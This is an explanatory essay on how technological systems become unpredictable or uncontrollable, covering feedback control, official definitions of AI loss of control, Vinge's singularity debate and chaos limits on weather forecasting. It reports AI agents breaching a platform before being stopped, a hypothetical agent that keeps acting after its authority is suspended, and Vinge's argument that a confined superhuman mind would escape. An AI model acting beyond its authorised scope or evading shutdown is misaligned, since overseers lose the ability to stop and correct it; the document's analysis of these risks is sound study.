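# How complex technological systems become unpredictable and uncontrollable

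## Prediction, control and what it means to lose them

A technological system becomes unpredictable when people can no longer foresee what it will do, and uncontrollable when they can no longer steer it. Discussions of power grids, financial markets and artificial intelligence often fail to distinguish the two. The technological singularity, Vernor Vinge's name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes existing models of the future fail, is primarily a loss of prediction. A reactor that overheats faster than its operators can cool it is a loss of control, even though physicists may have predicted how it would overheat. A few concepts from the study of feedback are enough to explain which mechanisms prevent prediction, control or both, and a heated room can illustrate nearly all of these concepts.

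### State, disturbance and feedback

A thermostat controls an electric heater in a room. It switches the heater on when the temperature falls to 19 °C and off when it reaches 21 °C. The state of a system is the set of quantities that, together with the rules of change, determines what the system does next. The state of this room consists of the temperature and the position of the switch, because at 20 °C the room may be warming or cooling, depending on whether the heater is on.

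The rules of change are the two switching points plus the physics of heating and heat loss. With invented but plausible numbers, the physics looks like this:

dT/dt = 2u − (T − T_out)/10

Here T is the temperature of the room, T_out is the temperature outdoors, and t is the time in hours. The input u is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. The heater adds two degrees an hour, and each hour the room loses a tenth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. The outdoor temperature is a disturbance, an outside influence that changes the state and that nobody in the room chooses. When it is 5 °C outdoors, the heater has to run about three quarters of the time to hold the room around 20 °C.

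A controller observes a system and acts on it to keep it within chosen limits. The thermostat is a controller, and so are a train driver and a banking regulator. The thermostat works by feedback, which means that it acts on the temperature it has just measured. A heater on a timer depends on a forecast instead. Someone who expects it to be 5 °C outdoors might set the timer to run the heater for three quarters of every hour. If it is actually 2 °C, the timer doesn't adjust and the room cools to 17 °C. In the same weather, a thermostat would run the heater about nine tenths of the time and keep the room at its original temperature. Because feedback uses measurements instead of forecasts, it can keep a system under control even when predictions are wrong.

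Feedback does not entirely replace prediction. The designer of a thermostat has to know that switching on the heater warms the room. If the wires were crossed, the thermostat would heat a hot room and leave a cold one unheated. A controller can therefore work without a forecast of the disturbances, but its designer must be able to predict at least the direction of its actions' effects, at least until the next measurement.

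### Three kinds of prediction

How well anyone can predict what the room will do depends on what they want to know. To predict its exact state, such as the temperature to a tenth of a degree at ten past three next Thursday and whether the heater will be on, they would need a better hour-by-hour weather forecast than any that exists. Long-run averages are much easier to predict. A few years of weather records give a good estimate of how many hours the heater will run in January, and electricity companies plan using estimates of this sort. The final outcome can be predicted without knowing how the temperature gets there. If the owner comes home to a cold house and turns the heating on, the room will end up between 19 °C and 21 °C.

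Being able to answer one of these questions does not mean being able to answer the others. No one can predict the next number at roulette, but on a wheel with a single zero the casino knows that a bet on one number loses an average of 1/37 of the stake, or 2.7%. The path of a marble dropped into a bowl is hard to compute, but the marble always comes to rest at the bottom. Conversely, a spectator at a football match can forecast the next second of play rather well without knowing who will win. When people call a system unpredictable, they usually mean that its exact state is hard to predict, which hardly matters for many decisions. A fire insurer, for example, can set premiums without knowing which houses will burn.

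### Prediction without control, and control without prediction

A train on a working railway is predictable and under control. The timetable gives its position to within minutes, and the driver and signallers can slow or stop it. Much of the predictability comes from the control, because staff act to bring a late train back on schedule.

People can predict a solar eclipse but cannot control it. Astronomers can give its date and the track of its shadow decades ahead, which lets people prepare. Operators of grids with a lot of solar generation, for instance, can schedule other power plants for the hours of shadow.

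The heated room in unpredictable weather is the opposite case. Neither its owner nor its thermostat can forecast Wednesday's cold front or the minute at which the heater will next switch on, yet the room stays between 19 °C and 21 °C. The owner can reliably predict that outcome, but only because the thermostat works. Without it, the owner would have to forecast the weather to predict the room's temperature. People who lose control of a system can therefore also lose the ability to make predictions they took for granted.

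Seismologists cannot predict the day, place and size of the next large earthquake, and engineers cannot stop a fault from slipping. Seismologists can estimate the chance of a large earthquake in a region over the next thirty years, and engineers use these estimates to write building codes. People also have some influence over faults, since pumping waste water underground can set off earthquakes, but this falls short of control because nobody can use it to keep the movement of a major fault within chosen limits.

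### Uncontrolled and uncontrollable

Suppose the battery in the thermostat dies while the owner is away, and the room gets cold. The room is uncontrolled because nobody is controlling it, but it is still controllable, since a neighbour with a spare key and a new battery could fix the problem. Now suppose the thermostat works perfectly, but it is −5 °C outdoors. The heater can lift the room at most 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature, so even if it runs constantly, the room settles at 15 °C. The thermostat is controlling the room as well as the equipment allows, but the room is uncontrollable because no action the controller can take will keep it within the chosen limits or bring it back in the time available.

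An uncontrolled system needs someone to take charge of it, but putting someone in charge of an uncontrollable system achieves nothing unless something else also changes, such as the equipment or the goal. A heater 50% more powerful could hold the room at 25 °C in the same frost, so whether the room is controllable depends partly on the heater. The owner could also lower the target to 15 °C, which the weak heater can maintain and which is ample if the aim is only to keep the pipes from freezing.

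Whether a system can be controlled also depends on the time available. Suppose a power cut has let the room cool to 15 °C on a day when it is 5 °C outdoors. With the heater at full power, the room reaches about 16 °C after an hour and takes a little over five hours to get back to 19 °C. The heater can therefore restore 19 °C in time for a guest who arrives in the evening, but not for one who arrives in an hour. A claim that a system is uncontrollable is incomplete without a stated controller, time limit and set of acceptable outcomes.

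Control theory uses a looser sense of control. In the standard textbook definition, a system is controllable if some choice of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. The heated room is controllable in this sense because the definition allows inputs of any size, so the heater can be arbitrarily strong and can even run in reverse as a cooler. Real controllers have limited inputs and limited time, and most of the difficulty in controlling real systems comes from these limits.

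The power cut also illustrates recoverability. A system that has left its limits is recoverable if the controller can still bring it back in the time that matters. Recoverability is a matter of degree, since recovery may take few resources, take a ruinous amount or be impossible. Recovery also doesn't necessarily undo the harm. If the pipes burst during the power cut, the heater will restore the temperature by evening but won't repair the water damage to the floor.

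### How official bodies define loss of control of AI

Loss of control occurs when a system's controller can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop it. The phrase has become a policy term in the debate on AI, where it is mostly applied to agents, which are programs that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The term is common there, but its meaning is not fully settled. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that writers on the subject often don't define control, so it is unclear what exactly people lose.

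Two international bodies define loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research published in February with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Under this definition the loss need not be permanent, but an escape that engineers end quickly and easily does not count.

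The other body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly established in August 2025. In its first report, the *Preliminary Report* of 1 July 2026, the Panel (2026) warned that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. Its definition of losing control comes from a later, shorter thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which it released in an advance unedited version on 21 September. According to the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel considers control lost when humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. That wording sets no condition on how long the situation lasts or what it would take to end it.

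Suppose a company's agents get beyond the reach of its engineers for two days, and on the third day the engineers find a way to shut them down at modest expense. Humans lost control for two days under the Panel's definition, but never lost it under that of Bengio and colleagues, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. This difference in definitions explains some disagreements that seem to be about facts. In November 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that significant loss-of-control events were already happening, Hindustan Times reported, and gave the example of OpenAI's agents breaching the AI platform Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues had described loss of control as a hypothesised scenario. They wrote before that breach, but they could have described loss of control the same way afterwards, since OpenAI did stop the agents.

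Bengio and colleagues chose the narrower definition deliberately. They acknowledge that loss-of-control scenarios vary in severity and speed, but they single out the worst ones to separate them from everyday cases in which an AI system does something its users did not want. This keeps attention on the outcomes that would matter most. The drawback is that anyone who waits for a case to satisfy the definition will learn of it when little can be done. The Panel's definition applies earlier, while recovery may still be possible, but it covers both a two-day lapse and a lasting catastrophe. The word "reliably" is also important in the Panel's definition, because an operator who has stopped a system once, perhaps by luck, has not shown that the next attempt will work. The Panel makes a similar point about the Hugging Face breach, noting that people's success in halting those agents does not assure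 that they can keep more capable ones under control.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts cases into three grades by severity and persistence, which avoids having to choose a single definition. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the threshold of economic damage that United States agencies use to identify national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though not impossible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. Roughly, Bengio and colleagues' definition covers the strict cases and the most damaging bounded ones, while the Panel's wording can apply to all three grades.

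Neither official definition sets a time limit or names a controller more specific than "anyone" or "humans", and a practical test needs both. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on military uses in Eurasia Review, proposes that control has failed when accountable people can no longer prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside the system's authorised scope within the time that the mission requires. It gives the example of an officer who finds that an AI system's data are unreliable and suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but a subordinate agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely. Somebody may well shut that agent down the next day, so nothing irreversible need have happened to the system itself, but control of this operation has failed. The example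 also shows that a stop command is of little use if the controller cannot check whether it worked.

All these definitions most naturally fit cases in which an AI system acts against its overseers. Bengio and colleagues call this active loss of control and distinguish it from the passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that enough disruption can end human control without any AI system gaining it. Similarly, a storm that tears the roof off the heated room ends the thermostat's control of the temperature without gaining control of it.

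## The technological singularity as a limit on foresight

The best-known claim that technology will advance beyond our ability to predict it goes back to a conversation between the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleague John von Neumann. In a tribute published in May 1958, the year after von Neumann died, Ulam recalled that they had discussed the accelerating progress of technology, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Taken literally, the remark is about how much will change, not whether anyone can foresee it. For example, a tenant who knows that her landlord will demolish the house next spring can foresee that her affairs will not continue as she knows them.

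Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, turned the idea into a claim about foresight in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He quoted Ulam but thought that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge's own argument depends on the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whether in computers, in networks together with their users, through close links between people and machines, or through biology. He expected such intelligence to speed up progress and create still more capable successors, a process that the mathematician I. J. Good had named an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our old models must be discarded".

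Vernor Vinge gave two reasons for thinking that foresight would fail. One was the experience of hard science-fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology may do. They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations reached it soon, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". The other was an analogy with the rise of humans, which other animals did not foresee. Neither is strong evidence. A novelist has to imagine characters, conversations and daily life, which takes far more detail than most forecasts do. Animals failed to foresee human civilisation partly because they make no forecasts of that kind.

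### What the metaphor means

Vinge (2005) explained in slides for a conference talk why he chose the word "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function loses some kind of regularity, though it need not become infinite there. The function |x|, the distance of a number from zero, has a mild singularity at x = 0. To the left of zero, its graph falls by one for each unit to the right. Someone who had seen only that half would extend the line and predict −1 at x = 1, where the true value is +1. The function stays finite, and a second simple rule describes it for positive numbers, but the first rule no longer works.

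The metaphor also draws on general relativity, whose equations break down at the centre of a black hole. Most physicists think this means they need a better theory there. In 1998 Vinge described a singularity in similar terms, as a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description. He denied that anything would become infinite in the technological singularity, and conceded that the name's greatest weakness was probably that it suggested otherwise.

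The image of an opaque wall supports a much stronger claim than that of a failed model. People can replace a failed model, as the second rule for |x| replaces the first, but they cannot see through an opaque wall. Vinge used both images, but in a 1995 interview with *Wired* he favored the wall, saying that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity.

### Vinge's dates

In the abstract of his essay, Vinge wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In the body, he expected it to be created in that period, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for three decades. Good, for example, had thought it more probable than not that an "ultraintelligent machine" would appear in the twentieth century.

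The forecast rested on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but estimates of how much hardware a mind needs differed enormously. According to Vinge, most participants at a workshop in August 1992 agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. A minority thought the power of the largest computers of the day was already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's, while another minority suspected the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion.

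The thirty years Vinge allowed, counted from the symposium, ended in March 2023 without a machine that people generally accepted as more intelligent than humans overall. As of December 2026, four years remain in his wider window, which runs through 2030. But Vinge set no test for deciding when the event has happened. AI systems already do some kinds of intellectual work better than people and other kinds worse, so observers could still disagree at the end of 2030 about whether he was right.

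Vinge never treated the singularity as certain. In September 1998, in an email discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he ranked the possible futures by likelihood and put "no Singularity" second, because engineers might never learn to manage the complexity of very large software. He also thought the singularity was probably on its way if the designers of the most powerful systems moved from deterministic software engineering to methods resembling biology. Something like this has happened, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that acquire their abilities through training instead of from rules that programmers write. This supports Vinge's view of how the technology would develop, but it is not evidence that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable.

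### Three claims under one name

Most of the arguments about unknowability come from a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised in 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge then replied, and an email discussion followed. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments.

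The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people used "the singularity" to mean at least three things: Verticality, a time of extremely fast technological development; Superintelligence, the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence; and Unpredictability, a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If superintelligence arrived and change became very fast but forecasts still worked, it would be unclear whether Vinge had been mistaken about the singularity or whether no singularity had occurred.

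Bostrom doubted that Unpredictability would hold even if the other two claims were true. Speed alone does not make a process unpredictable. A chemical explosive goes off in a fraction of a second, yet engineers can calculate beforehand how much energy it will release. Inferring unpredictability from superintelligence requires a further argument that people cannot anticipate what a more intelligent agent will do.

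He also pointed out how strong the claim is. Under Unpredictability, people cannot know anything about the world after the singularity. People convinced of this would have no reason to try to bring the singularity about in a desirable way, because they could not anticipate how any present action would affect the world beyond it. This discouraging consequence does not prove the claim false, but it does make the claim hard to reconcile with the advice Vinge gave in the 1993 essay, where he wrote that people have the freedom to establish initial conditions, as someone setting off an avalanche does, even if the right nudge is unclear.

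Vinge even made predictions about superhuman minds. To support his claim that nobody could safely confine one, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that the prisoner, given some years, would surely find a way out. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters. His argument about losing control depends on a confident prediction that the prisoner will escape, although it doesn't require predicting how.

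Bostrom expected a superintelligence to start colonising space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. Most importantly, the creators of a superintelligence could influence its values, and its advanced technology would let it reshape the world to suit those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, and ask what world would best satisfy each one. Bostrom expected history to settle into one of these worlds.

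Bostrom acknowledged that such a forecast might contain little detail. Even someone who knew that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure might be unable to work out which physical arrangement of the universe does so, or to imagine what living in it would feel like. A more serious difficulty is that the forecast assumes the superintelligence ends up with its creators' values. Bostrom thought it would unless they made a serious mistake, in which case the values of influential people would no longer indicate where the world is heading. The prediction therefore depends on control, as does the forecast of the heated room's temperature.

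### Goldfish, insects and fog

Vinge had compared humans facing their superhuman successors to goldfish facing humans. Hanson rejected the comparison because it places all minds on a single scale and assumes that none can understand another much higher up. He thought the important difference was one of kind. In theories of language and computation, general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, differ sharply from far more restricted ones. Goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of abstract understanding. Humans have that capacity, their sciences of mind already describe many possible kinds of mind, and groups of people can understand things that no single member does. If new minds required new concepts, Hanson saw little reason to think people could not develop or learn them.

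This is a good argument against permanent incomprehension but a weaker one for foresight. A student can learn quantum mechanics from a textbook even if they could not have predicted it in 1890. The physicist Michael Nielsen noted in his own comment that understanding does not necessarily imply predictability.

Hal Finney, a participant in the email discussion, accepted the comparison with lower animals but questioned its implications, arguing that insects do predict people at the level of detail that matters to them. Butterflies flee from large animals, which helps them avoid humans with nets, and lice and cockroaches live off people successfully. As Finney and colleagues discussed, humans might similarly foresee some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour without understanding the thinking behind it. However, a cockroach can predict some human behaviour most of the time and still fail completely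 when it matters most. Its instincts work well until somebody invents an insecticide, which it could not have anticipated from previous experience.

Hanson concluded that there was no sharp horizon. He wrote that the view of the future fades "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", and that new kinds of mind might make it somewhat harder to foresee. Nielsen was more exact, proposing that an event is predictable to some degree whenever people have grounds for giving its possible outcomes unequal probabilities. Nobody could be certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but the evidence beforehand strongly favoured Bill Clinton over Bob Dole. By this standard, the future would be totally unpredictable only if people had no reason to consider any future more likely than any other.

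Nielsen argued that people can rule out some futures. Faster-than-light signals could carry messages into the past, so very likely no intelligence will ever send them. In 1982 two groups of researchers used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to show that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. People may therefore be able to discover further limits on future technology without knowing what that technology will be. Nielsen admitted that such limits are arguably not the most interesting ones. He was unsure how much anyone could say about future political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even in the present world.

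### Whose horizon?

Alexander Chislenko, an AI theorist, objected to the idea of a single point at which prediction fails. He noted that every prediction is made by a particular observer, who estimates certain quantities a certain time ahead. In his view, nobody has an adequate model of the interactions on which the course of modern civilisation depends, so for most people the singularity has already arrived. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon is specific to an observer and moves with them. He thought that research organisations might come to model the whole system better than any of their predecessors, even as it grew beyond what individuals could understand.

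Michael Lorrey, whom den Otter (1998) quoted in a reply, took this further, reasoning that as people become more intelligent they will also be able to imagine more, so the singularity will always stay ahead of them. A horizon may keep receding in this way, but superintelligence cannot, because its creation would be an event with a date. Whether the horizon recedes or closes in as that date approaches depends on whether people improve as fast as what they are trying to predict.

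How far ahead people can foresee also depends on what counts as a failure of foresight. In the mailing-list post *Re: The Singularity*, one contributor wrote that people in 1798 could not predict what 1898 would be like, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998. By that standard, history contains many singularities. The contributor thought Vinge was worried about a rarer failure, in which people cannot even imagine the possibilities, let alone predict which one will happen.

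Chislenko's argument also bears on control, where the horizon that matters is that of the regulator or company in charge of the technology. If they cannot foresee what it will do next year, their ability to steer it is at risk. A citizen who cannot foresee this loses little control, because citizens had little to begin with.

### Vinge's reply

Vinge summed up his position by saying that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He was comparing this progress with earlier inventions, so his claim still allows for a good deal of knowledge about it.

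Vinge wrote that his intuition still favoured the stronger claim, though he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way, perhaps slowly. Over the previous five or ten years, he had also found a more moderate picture increasingly plausible. A superhuman being might have a conscious part no deeper than a human mind, which made decisions based on an enormous amount of unconscious processing. To an observer, it would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge considered such a being fairly easy to imagine, because human consciousness is probably also a small part of what goes on in a human mind.

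Hanson had complained that the word "unknowable" stopped intelligent people from thinking about the future, and asked Vinge to rebuke the admirers who used it to silence others. Vinge answered that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds despite his intuition. He added that such speculation would be a matter of life and death if the transition were gradual.

The reply largely satisfied Hanson, who wrote in a follow-up message that it was hard to object much to the phrase "qualitatively less understandable". He now thought they really disagreed about timing, because Vinge expected a transformation within a few years that most people would accept as possible over a billion. A few days later, Hanson complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. The complaint has some force, because Vinge gave no measure of understandability,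 so it is unclear how anyone would check whether one advance was qualitatively less understandable than another. Vinge still kept to the milder wording. In 2005 he described what lies beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", and Orban reports in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that in 2008 he spoke of a future that becomes difficult to comprehend.

### Which version survives

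Much of the confusion comes from the word "singularity". In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg counts nine meanings of it in the literature. Five concern the course of growth: change accelerates, technology improves itself, intelligence explodes, progress becomes infinite in a finite time, or growth passes its fastest point and begins to slow. Three others describe a transition: the emergence of superintelligence, a shift to a new form of organisation, and a crisis caused by growing complexity and interconnection. Only the remaining one, the "prediction horizon", which Sandberg credits to Vinge, is about foresight. He adds that Vinge's essay mixes several meanings, and that some people have wrongly dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they thought it involved a mathematical infinity.

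Later philosophers have argued mainly about growth. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, and *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) attacks the growth assumptions behind that idea. Resolving this dispute would not settle how much people can foresee.

Some things can be known about the future beyond a singularity. Physics excludes some futures, knowledge of an agent's aims makes others more likely, and Vinge himself relied on predictions about superhuman minds when he argued that nobody could confine them. The claim that existing models would fail is much more credible than the claim that nothing can be known, but it does not affect all forecasts equally. The exact course of events is unpredictable anyway, because experts are usually weak at long-term forecasting even without a singularity, as Sandberg notes. A singularity would do more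 damage to forecasts based on long-run averages. Estimates of how long it takes to develop a vaccine or a weapon rely on records of human researchers working at human speed, which would no longer apply if machines took over the research. A forecast of the final outcome could hold up better if the forecaster knew what the most capable agents were trying to achieve.

Feedback can make up for poor forecasts, so people can keep control of a system after their model of it fails, as long as they still know roughly what their actions will do and have time to correct errors. The time available would depend on the speed of what Vinge called the takeoff. In his 2005 slides he distinguished a soft takeoff, which lasts years, from a hard one, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. In a soft takeoff, people could notice that their models had failed and build better ones while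 they still had some influence over events. In a hard takeoff, they would probably lose control before they had worked out what was wrong with their forecasts.

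## Chaos: how small errors defeat prediction without defeating control

Vinge expected forecasts to fail once something more intelligent than people appeared. Forecasts can also fail for systems that contain no intelligence and follow simple, fully known rules, if those systems are chaotic. A chaotic system's rules involve no randomness and its state stays within bounds, but tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Nobody can measure the starting state perfectly, so the error grows until the forecast is useless.

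The definition includes bounds because exponential divergence alone doesn't make a system unpredictable. Two savings accounts that start a penny apart and earn the same interest rate move apart exponentially, but the balances grow just as fast, so the gap stays the same tiny fraction of the total. A chaotic system stays within a fixed range, and the gap between two nearly identical states widens until it is about as large as that range. By then, knowing one state gives almost no information about the other.

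### The prediction horizon

Suppose two states of a chaotic system start a small distance δ₀ apart. After a time t, the distance between them is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states move apart. It is positive in a chaotic system and negative in a system where differences die out, such as a marble settling in a bowl. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of Δ has a useful forecast until δ(t) reaches Δ. Solving for the time at which this happens gives

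T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If Δ is as large as the system's ordinary variation, T is the prediction horizon, after which a forecast of the exact state is no better than a guess from long-run averages. Forecasts fail sooner for uses that need more accuracy. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a "predictable time horizon" as the average time for which a forecast's accuracy stays above a chosen threshold.

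Better measurement reduces δ₀, but because the horizon depends on the logarithm of δ₀, each tenfold improvement in accuracy extends it by only 2.3/λ. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, call these logarithmic returns. A faster computer doesn't change this, because λ is a property of the system being forecast.

### Pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates the prediction horizon for a flat, frictionless pinball table, where the ball bounces among three round discs of radius R = 2 cm with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. Two balls travelling side by side, a tiny distance d apart, hit the first disc at slightly different points. Because the disc is curved, its surface faces a slightly different direction at each point. For a nearly head-on hit, these directions differ by an angle of d/R. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle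 at which it arrived, so the balls' new directions differ by twice as much, 2d/R. After crossing the gap to the next disc, the balls are about (2L/R)d apart, which is five times the original distance. Glancing hits separate them even more.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five, so the Lyapunov exponent is at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. If a launcher could place the ball to within the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, the uncertainty after 12 bounces would be 5¹² times larger, or 2.4 cm. This exceeds the radius of a disc, so nobody could predict whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it. A launcher a thousand times less accurate would still allow a forecast of seven or eight bounces, so a thousandfold improvement in accuracy extends the forecast by only about four bounces.

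Measuring the ball's position to better than an atom's width would not help for long. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the added precision makes the ball's velocity less certain, which would spoil the forecast after a similar number of bounces. A superintelligence with better cameras and machining might outdo people after eight bounces, but Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces ahead.

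### Where the two-week limit on weather forecasts comes from

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found chaos in equations that describe moving fluids. His *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) showed that when such a system stays within bounds and never repeats itself, slightly different starting states can ordinarily develop into considerably different ones. He did not use the word "chaos", and according to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*, the paper attracted little interest at first.

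The weather never repeats itself exactly, which shows that it is unstable in this way, but Lorenz (1982) pointed out that this does not show how far ahead we can forecast it. Most estimates come from running a computer model from two slightly different starting states and measuring how quickly the runs diverge. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in 14 days, and making the measurements ten times more accurate would extend the forecast by more than 16 days.

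*The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) gave a reason to expect much less. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from gusts of wind to storms thousands of kilometres across. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (Rotunno and Snyder, 2008) explains that his theory applies to flows in which errors double faster at smaller scales and spread from smaller scales to larger ones. Suppose, with numbers chosen for simplicity, that errors in features 1,000 km wide take 7 days to ruin a global forecast, that errors in features 500 km wide take 3.5 days to reach the 1,000 km scale, and that the delay halves again each time the feature size halves. A network that measured everything down to 1,000 km would allow a 7-day forecast. Measuring down to 500 km would extend the forecast to 10.5 days, and measuring down to 250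 km would extend it to 12.25 days, but no network, however fine, could extend it past 14 days.

This barrier is stricter than the one in the horizon formula, where each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time to the forecast. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) argue in *The real butterfly effect* that Lorenz used "butterfly effect" to mean this absolute barrier, rather than sensitivity to the starting state alone. It is less clear how often the barrier limits forecasts in practice. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that, in simulations of two winter storms, most of the starting error was at the largest scales. This suggests that regional forecasts may often fail because of errors in large weather systems, which better measurements could reduce.

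### Testing the limit with machine-learned models

Machine-learned weather models give researchers a new way to test the two-week limit. These models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and most have no laws of physics programmed into them. They run fast enough for researchers to try many slightly different starting states. Vonich and Hakim did this with GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind. For 732 starting times in 2020, they compared GraphCast's forecast with the weather that followed and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. The average error at ten days fell by 86%. In 61 cases that they adjusted over a longer window, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

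No weather service could have issued these forecasts, because finding the starting states required knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim claim only to have shown that such starting states exist. That isn't trivial, since they could adjust only about 1.6% as many numbers as the longest weather record they were trying to match contained. But when they gave the same starting states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%. Part of the difference may come from Pangu-Weather using less of the adjusted information, but some of the adjustments were probably compensating for GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting errors in the record of the atmosphere.

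Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tried to separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model. For 36 starting dates in 2017, adjusting only the GraphCast model reduced the error over ten days by 76%, adjusting only the starting state reduced it by 79%, and adjusting both reduced it by 80%. Because the two adjustments worked about equally well, the improvement doesn't show whether the model or the starting state was wrong. In a further experiment, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The two models then agreed much better, but they could still share the same faults. Vonich and Hakim now say it is uncertain whether their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit on prediction, because they cannot tell meaningful correction from overfitting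 to one particular stretch of weather.

Another problem with using these models to measure the atmosphere's limit is that they seem to lack the mechanism Lorenz described in 1969. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts, and found that they reproduced the rapid early growth of small-scale errors poorly. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to training data that leave out small and fast motions. The models are still chaotic, but their tiny errors grow at a steady exponential rate, as in the horizon formula, instead of growing faster the smaller they are.

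Pangu-Weather illustrates the effect because it has versions with different time steps. The version with a 24-hour step does not reproduce the rapid growth of small errors, and its forecasts stay skilful for 9.3 days. In the version with a one-hour step, small errors grow much faster and skill lasts only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simple artificial atmosphere, where they could train networks on complete data. Those networks reproduced the rapid growth, but their large-scale forecasts were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on coarse data.

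Leaving out the small motions therefore improves forecasts, but a model that lacks Lorenz's barrier can't be used to test whether the atmosphere has one. Vonich and Hakim suggested in their first paper that the small scales might have little influence on the large ones, since otherwise no starting state should give a good 30-day forecast. This inference depends on the result they have since come to doubt. Nobody has proved or overturned the estimated two-week limit.

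### Why long-run averages survive

Dong and Mengaldo (2026) report in *S2S-JEPA* that machine-learned weather models excel for about two weeks and then deteriorate. They argue that this is largely because the models are trained to predict fine details that are unpredictable so far ahead. Their model forecasts only the slowly varying parts of the weather. It performs about as well as the leading physics-based system from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and outperforms it on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

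A simple model of a fish pond explains why averages can remain predictable after the exact state has become unpredictable. Let x be this year's population as a fraction of the most fish the pond could ever hold. Next year's population is

x → r x(1 − x)

where r is the breeding rate. A small population multiplies by almost r, while a large one falls because of crowding. At r = 4 the population is chaotic, with errors doubling each year on average. An owner who knows x to within a millionth and can tolerate an error of 0.1 can forecast the population for about 17 years.

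From almost any starting population, x averages 0.5 over the long run and is below 0.1 in about 20% of years. A small error in the starting count changes the order in which the pond goes through its possible states, but not how often it reaches each one. The long-run averages depend on these frequencies, so they can still be predicted when the population in a particular year no longer can.

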